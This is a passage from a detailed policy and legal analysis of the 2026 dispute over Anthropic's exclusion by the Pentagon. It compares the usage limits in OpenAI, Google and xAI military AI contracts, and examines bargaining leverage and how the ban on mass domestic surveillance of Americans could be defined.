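Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier that acts in good faith has little protection. If it openly explains its restrictions, the explanation is evidence that it controls what the product will do. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the definition could cover all of them, and the Pentagon would in practice decide which ones to exclude. CCIA warned that this turns a law against malicious foreign cyber espionage into a tool for pressing American suppliers over contract terms.

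The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Responding to Lin's ruling, the institute's Joel Thayer agreed that national security should not end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

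Thayer's argument is strongest against a supplier whose model the military already depends on. If a company refuses the clause before anyone has installed its product, the military loses nothing it relies on, and the Pentagon would have a harder time showing that it needed to do more than decline to buy. The D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's history inside government systems, so a new supplier could try to argue that its case is different. But section 4713 allows challenges only in that court, which gives the Pentagon good reason to prefer this statute to section 3252 next time.

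The September ruling supports the permissiveness hypothesis in one respect, because it lets the Pentagon penalize companies for stricter terms as well as decline to buy from them. How much that changes other companies' behavior depends on whether they expect the Pentagon to use the power again and whether the ruling survives.

### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contrasted the panel's reliance on a dictionary with Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

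The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and full appeals courts rehear few cases. Even if the judges agreed to rehear this one, the exclusion would stay in force unless they suspended it.

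In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment, which it would usually have 60 days to do. If it has, the Ninth Circuit could agree with Lin about section 3252 without contradicting the D.C. Circuit, because the statutes differ. Agreeing with her about the First Amendment would be harder, because Lin and the D.C. Circuit gave opposite accounts of why the Pentagon acted.

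## What other AI companies agreed to

On February 27, 2026, a few hours after Hegseth announced his penalties for Anthropic, he and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said they had agreed in principle to replace Claude with OpenAI's models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. The agreement covered the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI explained the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It published a few paragraphs of the contract to support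 this claim, but their wording is narrower than the red lines.

### OpenAI's February terms

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow. It then sets limits, most of which refer to rules the Pentagon already had to follow.

The Pentagon may not let the models direct autonomous weapons on their own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The clause prohibits nothing when no such rule applies, and Directive 3000.09, for example, does not require a person to approve each attack. The clause on other high-stakes decisions is similarly limited to those that already need a human decision-maker's approval. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* points out a similar gap in Altman's public statement, in which he promised "human responsibility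 for the use of force" but did not go as far as Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Repeating an existing rule in a contract can still be useful because it lets the supplier complain of a breach, whereas an official who ignores an internal directive normally answers only to superiors. OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The reliability hypothesis predicts terms like this. But the published text sets no error rate and gives OpenAI no role in deciding whether a system has passed.

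OpenAI also says the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its policies, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". This claim is most convincing for the directive, which the contract cites by date. The date matters because Trump ordered Hegseth in June to update the directive. The claim is weaker for the clause on human control, which mentions "Department policy" without a date, and for the general permission, which refers to "applicable law". That phrase would usually mean the law in force when the Pentagon acts. An unpublished clause may settle the point.

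The February limits on surveillance mostly listed existing law. They required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, an executive order and its own directives. They also barred it from using the models for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but a lawyer could argue that any monitoring program with some rules is not "unconstrained".

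#### Limits that depend on technology

OpenAI relies heavily on how it delivers the models. The Pentagon can use them only through the cloud, not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", a set of safeguards that includes classifiers it can update to detect prohibited uses. Company engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon is respecting the red lines.

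A filter that OpenAI controls could in principle block a lawful request, so the technical limits may restrict the Pentagon more than the contract's wording does. Anthropic had nothing comparable for Claude Gov. How much the limits restrict the Pentagon depends on what OpenAI chooses to filter, which it has not described in detail. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, but that discretion does not appear in the contract paragraphs it published.

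OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, so offering its models only through the cloud rules out that use. The argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is less persuasive for a weapon with a dependable connection, or for a system in which a cloud model picks the targets and simpler software guides the missile. In those cases, the protection would have to come from OpenAI's filters or from the conditional clause on human control.

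Some of the contract's oversight terms are secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described a version dated February 27, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The readable part allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. OpenAI presents these engineers as a safeguard, but they are therefore also there to help the armed forces use the product.

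OpenAI says the phrase "minimal refusal rates" appeared only in a draft. But The Intercept reported that both sides signed a paper on February 6 indicating that OpenAI had agreed to a contract version with the same number as the document containing the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, since government offices do mix up drafts, but only the complete signed text would prove it.

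### The March amendment on surveillance

On March 2, OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had added wording on surveillance to their February deal. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible". The change followed widespread criticism that the original terms were vague, according to The Intercept (2026). Altman has called the February deal "definitely rushed".

Under the new wording, the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans with personal information bought from commercial sellers.

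This is the clearest published example of a limit stricter than "any lawful use". In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. If the Pentagon may lawfully search those datasets for particular Americans, the amendment stops it from using OpenAI's models to do so.

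The Pentagon could still argue for a narrower reading of the amendment. Its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might mean that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could also allow analysts to pick up information about Americans while looking for something else. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow such incidental surveillance.

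OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. No law required the Pentagon to exclude them, so this was a further concession. OpenAI did not include the assurance in the contract wording it quoted, and it is unclear whether the contract contains it. The assurance also applies only to this agreement. According to Jack Poulson, OpenAI has a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace.

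### Google's agreement

Google signed its deal for classified military work at 4 p.m. on April 27, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide access to its models through an API, which lets the customer's software send them requests. The Decoder reported that Google called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November.

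Google has not published its contract with the Pentagon. The known wording comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, as relayed by other publications. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", but the models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons (including target selection) or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control".

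Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quoted Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, who wrote that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. A court might still use the sentence to interpret other parts of the contract, but Google would have trouble suing over it. The condition about oversight weakens the sentence further, because it seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, Google's terms do not discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as officials supervise it appropriately.

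The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This requirement is the largest known difference from OpenAI's deal, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's contract as more permissive because of it. A Google spokesperson said the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight."

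OpenAI said in February that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Two months later, Google accepted looser ones. The Pentagon may have declined to repeat OpenAI's terms, or Google may not have insisted on them. Either way, OpenAI's terms did not become a minimum for the industry, which lends some support to the permissiveness hypothesis.

On February 11, Google told the government that it was leaving a different military project, a $100 million prize challenge to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that has given up control over how a customer uses its general-purpose model can still decide which custom systems it will build.

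### xAI and the other suppliers

xAI had signed before either of them. On February 23, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported a defense official's confirmation that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. It has not disclosed whether the contract names any prohibited uses, who controls Grok's safeguards, or when the company may withdraw.

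The Pentagon announced a larger group of companies on May 1. Its first press release named seven, and it added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. The final version, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle), the chip designer Nvidia, and four developers of AI models: Google, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. It describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms for any company.

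Reflection, a newer firm, had not released a model to the public by July, according to Warren. The announcement does not specify which models each company will provide. If Amazon or Microsoft hosts another developer's model, that developer's terms might still apply, as Anthropic's did when contractors supplied Claude.

Warren wrote on July 6 that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the permission for lawful use. She asked whether all eight companies had identical terms, and whether any of them had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

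The Intercept's documents resolve little of this. By September the government had released a redacted version of OpenAI's classified-network contract but had not yet released the other companies' equivalent contracts. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but that is weak evidence about the agreements themselves, which nobody outside the government and the companies has seen.

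The documents show that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each agreed in their 2025 prototype contracts to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products. These duties show that the Pentagon wanted to know about risks, as the reliability hypothesis predicts. But a briefing is a much weaker requirement than a test that a model can fail, and the readable parts of the contracts are too incomplete to show whether they also contain such tests.

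### The terms compared

Anthropic's terms appear in the first row for comparison. "Undisclosed" means that neither the company nor the Pentagon has published the term and no press reports have described it.

| Supplier | Permitted uses | Named prohibitions | Control over safeguards | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Most lawful uses | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery | Ordinary contract remedies, including ending the supply |
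| OpenAI (February 27, amended March 2) | All lawful purposes | Directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control; decisions that already need human approval; intentional domestic surveillance | OpenAI says it has full discretion | OpenAI says it can terminate if the Pentagon breaks the terms |
| Google (April 27) | Any lawful government purpose | None that is clearly binding; "should not" wording on surveillance and weapons | Google must help adjust settings and filters on request | No veto over lawful operations; termination terms undisclosed |
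| xAI (reported February 23) | All lawful use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection (May 1) | Lawful operational use | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

OpenAI describes its right to terminate the contract as a response to a breach, so it may not cover a lawful use that OpenAI merely disliked. To terminate, OpenAI would have to show that a use broke one of the contract's limits, several of which depend on how the Pentagon interprets its own policies.

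### Whether OpenAI got Anthropic's limits

The March amendment is the best evidence that OpenAI obtained much the same limits. According to the anonymous source who spoke to Axios, Michael's last offer to Anthropic would have required it to allow the analysis of Americans' data bought from brokers. Three days later, OpenAI's amendment prohibited deliberately monitoring Americans with such data. If the source was right, the Pentagon agreed in writing to a limit for OpenAI that it had just refused Anthropic. OpenAI's ban is also broader in one way, because it covers deliberate domestic surveillance of any size, while Anthropic's covered only mass surveillance.

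OpenAI can also argue that it is better able to enforce its limits. Anthropic's written prohibitions were stricter, but the company had no way to check that the Pentagon followed them. A supplier that cares mainly about what happens in practice could reasonably prefer a weaker clause backed by a working filter.

The opposing case is that OpenAI's limits add nothing to "any lawful use". Hegseth had blacklisted Anthropic that same day for insisting on two limits, so it would be odd if he then granted them to OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten wrote that observers suspected from the start that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's or, at worst, "completely toothless". The February text mostly supports that suspicion, since nearly every limit in it applies only where some other rule already does. OpenAI also said the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for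 it, so the Pentagon may have thought it was giving up nothing.

Neither claim is right about both subjects. The unit in the earlier example wants a model to control drones as they search for enemy armored vehicles and attack without approval for each strike. Anthropic's terms would forbid this. OpenAI's published clause would allow it if neither the law nor Pentagon policy required human control. The main obstacle would be that OpenAI does not put its models on drones, but the Pentagon could ask for a new agreement without that limit, and OpenAI would then face the choice that Anthropic faced in February.

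OpenAI's amended contract appears to forbid analysts from using a model to track particular Americans through location records bought from a data broker, even if doing so is legal. OpenAI seems to have won most of Anthropic's limit on surveillance but little of its limit on weapons, though the redacted oversight section could change that assessment in either direction. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but his summary of the weapons limit left out the condition in the published clause.

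The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits because OpenAI tied most of them to laws and Pentagon policies. Officials could then sign without conceding that a company sets rules for the military, which was Michael's stated objection to Anthropic's terms.

The deal is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might interfere during an operation. OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and can update them, so it has more practical power to block a lawful request than Anthropic had once its model was deployed. That arrangement also conflicts with the limits on suppliers' control in Trump's June order. OpenAI and the Pentagon may have revised their terms since then, or officials may have approved OpenAI's safeguards in advance.

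### Public usage policies

A company that negotiates a separate government contract doesn't have to change the policy it publishes for everyone else. The public policy OpenAI adopted in November 2026 is stricter than its Pentagon terms, though the contract can fit within the policy's exceptions for particular partners.

Google told the BBC in October that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Since their 2025 revision, the principles have not ruled out an agreement like the one Google signed in April, though they still call for human oversight and testing. It is unclear whether Google, xAI or the other suppliers changed their public usage policies because of the 2026 agreements.

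## Contract money, rival suppliers and bargaining power

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of its $33 billion annual revenue, so the Pentagon could not have put much pressure on the company just by threatening to withhold the money. The Pentagon had more leverage over Anthropic's other business, and it had rival suppliers that would accept its terms.

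### What the contract was worth

The $33 billion figure is about twice the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The S-1 is the prospectus that a US company files before first selling shares to the public. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, adds that $11.6 billion of the revenue came in the second quarter, and cites a Financial Times report that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. If that report is right, Anthropic took in about $33 billion in nine months, so the $33 billion figure is too low for the full year.

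The table compares $100 million with Anthropic's revenue at different times, converted to a yearly rate.

| Period | Revenue | Yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, just before the award | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| First quarter of 2026, when Hegseth gave his ultimatum | $4.7 billion | $18.8 billion | 0.5% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $32.6 billion | 0.3% |
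| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $67.2 billion | 0.15% |

The agreement was large for Anthropic when the company signed it in July 2025, but the company's growth had made it minor by the following February. Contracts with other agencies add little, because Anthropic says government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules accounted for several times as much, 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Dina reported.

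Some suppliers depend on the government much more. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, told investors in its prospectus that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business. Refusing the Pentagon's terms for an AI contract could damage a much larger relationship, so a contract of the same size gives the Pentagon more influence over SpaceX than over less dependent suppliers. That may help explain why xAI accepted "all lawful use" early, although the company may also have had no objection to it.

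### Pressure through contractors and investors

Hegseth's February ban would have made every military contractor choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If one of them had been a military contractor and dropped Claude, Anthropic could have lost about eight times the full value of its Pentagon agreement.

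Such losses could also come quickly. Usage-based charges made up 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and many customers had made no long-term commitment, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). But Anthropic has long-term obligations of its own, including an equipment lease that commits it to about $125 billion in rent over five years, so a sudden fall in sales would leave it with large bills it could not easily cut.

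Even the narrower exclusion under section 4713 can push contractors to drop Claude from their non-Pentagon work too. Four technology trade associations explained why in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract, including tools that never reach the Pentagon. Many contractors use Claude to write code or test their products' security, and often cannot tell afterward which lines of code it helped produce. A contractor therefore has to ask whether Claude is "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract." Some may decide it is cheaper to stop using Claude altogether than to prove they kept it out of their Pentagon work.

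The dispute over weapons and surveillance also affected work for civilian agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no part in it. One Anthropic partner, whose contract with the company was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its FDA work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic also faced pressure from investors because it was preparing to sell shares. Its draft prospectus covered Trump's order and the supply chain risk designation, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events" and warned of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome. In the public version, it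 said that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders, so the wording does not show that the losses were likely.

### Alleged and measured losses

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of penalties could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It also estimated that the penalties could cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least 20 times the most the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. Since government contracts bring in less than 1% of revenue, most of the loss would have had to come from private customers.

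Anthropic gave its customers a calmer account. On March 5, four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. He said it plainly applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two accounts are compatible, because Amodei described the legal reach of the Pentagon's letter, while the court estimate also covered Hegseth's wider ban and the damage to Anthropic's reputation. But Anthropic had reason to play down the harm when addressing customers and to stress it in court.

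The documented effects are smaller than the estimate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, many with the aim of ending it. Apart from the partner that switched models, the court's account includes no specific lost contract with a private customer and no total for the losses.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. When it filed its prospectus, more than 11,900 customers were paying at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed mainly to disappointing models and stronger competition.

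Those figures don't show that Anthropic's estimate was wrong. Judge Lin suspended the broadest penalties on March 26, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them, so nobody knows what the full set would have done over a year. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute. Still, any losses were too small to stop it from growing very fast.

Investors did not abandon Anthropic either. Its convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, gained $72.4 billion in value in the first half of 2026 because the company's valuation rose, Dina reported. Part of that rise may have come before the dispute. But in October, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, people familiar with Anthropic's plans for a November share sale told The Wall Street Journal that the sale could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The figure might have been higher without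 the dispute, but it does not suggest that investors saw the loss of Pentagon work as a serious threat.

### How the bargaining works

A buyer that dislikes a supplier's limits can keep the supplier's model and give up the prohibited uses, or switch to the best model available without those limits. It does better to accept the limits if

*L* < (*A* − *B*) + *S*

where *L* is the value of the prohibited uses, *A* is the value of the supplier's model with no limits, *B* is the value of the best rival model on the buyer's terms, and *S* is the cost of switching.

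For example, a model might save an office 100 hours of work a week without usage limits, but only 95 with them because they rule out some tasks. If the best rival without limits saves 90 hours, the office should keep the first model. If another company then offers a model without limits that saves 97 hours, the office should switch unless switching would cost more than the two extra hours a week are worth.

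The supplier's power therefore depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, plus the cost of replacing the supplier's model. The buyer gains power as more rivals accept its terms, because each new one might raise *B* and cannot lower it. If every leading developer insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them or use a much weaker model. But each developer can win business by accepting the Pentagon's terms while the others refuse.

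A supplier that accepts the buyer's terms may lose staff or customers and go against its own principles. If it refuses, it loses the contract revenue and risks any penalties the buyer can impose. Hegseth's threats raised the possible cost of refusing from $100 million a year to billions. Anthropic refused anyway, so it either valued its two limits very highly or expected the courts to block the worst penalties.

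The Pentagon's alternatives to Anthropic improved while it was pressing the company to change its usage policy. News of xAI's agreement came the day before Hegseth reminded Amodei of the Pentagon's other vendors, and OpenAI agreed in principle on the day of the deadline. Switching still took work, and by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider." With several suppliers, it can more easily replace the next one that refuses, which weakens the position of OpenAI and Google as well.

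The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use that Anthropic prohibited, so by its own account *L* was close to zero, and a simple comparison of models would have led it to keep Claude. It may still have wanted to keep those uses open, or feared disputes over what the limits covered. It also had reason to worry that if it accepted one company's limits, others could ask for their own. Preventing that could have been worth more to the Pentagon than any difference between Claude and its rivals.

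### The talks over Mythos

Anthropic regained some leverage with its Mythos model, which it offered through a defensive cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing. It announced the program on April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's order to all agencies, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that the district court cited, the White House budget office began setting up protocols for agencies to use the model.

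The Pentagon's National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos by April 19, while the department was defending Anthropic's exclusion in court. TechNet and the other trade associations pointed out this tension in their brief, which also cited an April 21 CNBC report that Trump considered a deal for Pentagon use "possible". In late August, Judge Lin wrote that the government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts."

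For one kind of work, Mythos seems to have widened the gap between *A* and *B* in the formula. Officials who wanted to find weaknesses in government software before attackers did had a strong reason to use the best tool, whatever they thought of the company.

The talks did not win Anthropic better contract terms, however. The company offered national security customers free help securing critical software, so the government did not have to choose between paying for Mythos and keeping its ban. Defensive cybersecurity also has little to do with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which let both sides cooperate without settling their dispute. The Pentagon kept removing Claude from its systems and reaffirmed the blacklist in September.

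Anthropic's most capable models also exposed it to government pressure through export restrictions. In June, the Commerce Department imposed them on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Officials may have had reasons unrelated to the Pentagon's contract terms, but Hegseth posted during the episode that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic. The restrictions interrupted sales of two major products to every customer, which the Pentagon could not have done by canceling a contract.

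### Staff, customers and trade associations

AI companies also risk losing employees and customers if they give the Pentagon what it wants. In 2018, Google declined follow-on work for Project Maven after its employees protested.

Employee pressure achieved less in 2026. Google signed its classified agreement in April, which surprised many of its AI researchers, according to Transformer. In October, EconoTimes reported resignations at Google DeepMind, and Google defended its process for reviewing government contracts. But Google had left the drone-swarm challenge after an ethics review, so internal objections may still matter more for a specific weapons project than for general access to a model.

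In Anthropic's lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies also filed a brief telling the district court that the penalties threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those who best understood the technology. Judge Lin cited the brief as evidence that the government's actions would discourage speech. The employees were defending the right to argue about military AI, and would not necessarily quit if their employers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

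Widespread public criticism had a more visible effect at OpenAI, which added its limits on domestic surveillance three days after announcing its February deal. Customers could also reward Anthropic for refusing by switching to Claude, and its revenue surged in the following months. But sales totals don't show whether buyers admired the refusal or wanted a better coding tool. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, customers left or held back mainly because of model quality, which would limit how much a company can gain or lose from its stance on military use.

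The trade associations warned of harm to the government itself. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available products wherever practicable, and companies normally sell these on their standard commercial terms. The associations argued that if a disagreement over such terms can lead to a supply chain risk designation, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. If enough of them left, the Pentagon would have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power.

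The largest suppliers have not behaved that way. The associations filed their brief on April 22, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Smaller companies may be more cautious, since they have less money to pay lawyers or rebuild a product around a different model.

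## Intelligence agencies and limits on surveillance

Intelligence agencies gather far more text, audio and data than their analysts can read, so language models are useful to them. A model can translate an intercepted conversation from a dialect that few employees speak, or search thousands of reports for the answer to a plain-language question. It can also link data sets, for example by matching a phone number in one database to the same person's shipping address in another.

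Intelligence agencies' demand for AI is growing. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency are reorganizing to adopt AI faster. Trump's June 2026 order on national security AI, NSPM-11, told agencies to start sharing data and models for common missions, which should make it easier to link records across agencies. The Senate's intelligence committee wants the CIA to use AI to speed the release of the Church Committee's files, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2026). The Church Committee investigated intelligence abuses, including spying on Americans, in the 1970s.

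AI suppliers already permit most intelligence work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, and the Pentagon's newer suppliers accept any lawful use. The disagreement is about linking records on Americans, which takes the same technical steps as mapping a foreign smuggling ring.

### Defining mass domestic surveillance

Anthropic's contract prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans", and each part of that phrase is open to argument.

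"Mass" surveillance implies a number of people, but an agency could easily get around any numerical limit. If a contract allowed profiles of up to 1,000 people, an agency could profile 999, or run many separate searches and justify each one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, avoided a number in its rules on purchased data. Its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires stricter handling when a data set contains a "substantial volume" of identifiable information about Americans.

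"Americans" could mean citizens, residents or everyone in the country. Intelligence rules normally protect "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents. In NSPM-11, Trump referred to the privacy of "American citizens". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that noncitizens also have constitutional and privacy rights. Phone and browsing records rarely show nationality, so an agency analyzing them may not know which ones belong to citizens.

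"Surveillance" might mean only gathering information, or it might also include analyzing information that someone else gathered. ODNI distinguishes "collection", in which an agency receives information, from "access", in which it views information that it doesn't store. An agency that pays to search a data broker's own database has only accessed the records, so a contract that bans "collection" might not cover the search. Such a ban also wouldn't clearly cover using a model to draw new conclusions from records the agency already has.

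A very broad definition would also rule out work that few people object to. If a supplier banned all analysis of Americans' records, an agency couldn't use its model to trace Americans kidnapped abroad or identify the victims of a foreign hacking campaign. A general phrase like Anthropic's avoids this problem, but the supplier and the agency may then have to argue about what it covers when someone proposes an actual program.

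### Profiles built from purchased records

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a year of phone location and web browsing records, with no names attached, covering 100,000 people in an American city. The agency has a model work out where each phone is kept overnight, match that address to property records, and add the browsing history. The model then writes a profile of each phone owner's job, friends, health, religion and politics. The agency says it wants to find people a foreign government might try to recruit.

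#### Under existing law

The purchase is probably lawful under current government practice. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that investigators needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of a person's location data from a phone company. That case did not involve a purchase, and agencies have continued to buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still does so, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). The public knows little about the scale of these purchases. In November, Sherman urged Congress in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026) to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses them.

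ODNI's rules would apply to the example even though the records have no names, because ODNI counts long-term location data as personally identifiable if an agency can match it to a particular person. Before buying the records, the agency would have to confirm its legal authority, assess the privacy risks, and consider whether masked or filtered data would still meet its needs. The agency's head, or a senior delegate, would then have to approve the purchase.

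The rules are looser once the agency has the data. ODNI suggests safeguards such as requiring a written justification and a senior official's approval for searches meant to return information about known Americans. But an agency that decides it needs extra safeguards has to adopt only "one or more measures", and staff training counts as one. ODNI does forbid using purchased data to punish people solely for exercising constitutional rights, so the agency could not build the profiles to penalize protesters. It could still build them to look for foreign recruits.

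These rules bind only the intelligence agencies, so a Pentagon office outside that group wouldn't have to follow them.

#### Under the supplier's contract

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency may use the model for the profiles if its lawyers consider the program legal, and the supplier has no separate grounds to object. If the agency skipped one of ODNI's steps, it might have broken only an internal policy, which would not necessarily make the use unlawful.

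Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance would very likely forbid the profiles, since they cover 100,000 people whom the agency has no particular reason to suspect. The agency might answer that it was conducting foreign counterintelligence and that "mass surveillance" means continuous monitoring. OpenAI's March amendment is clearer because it specifically covers deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data.

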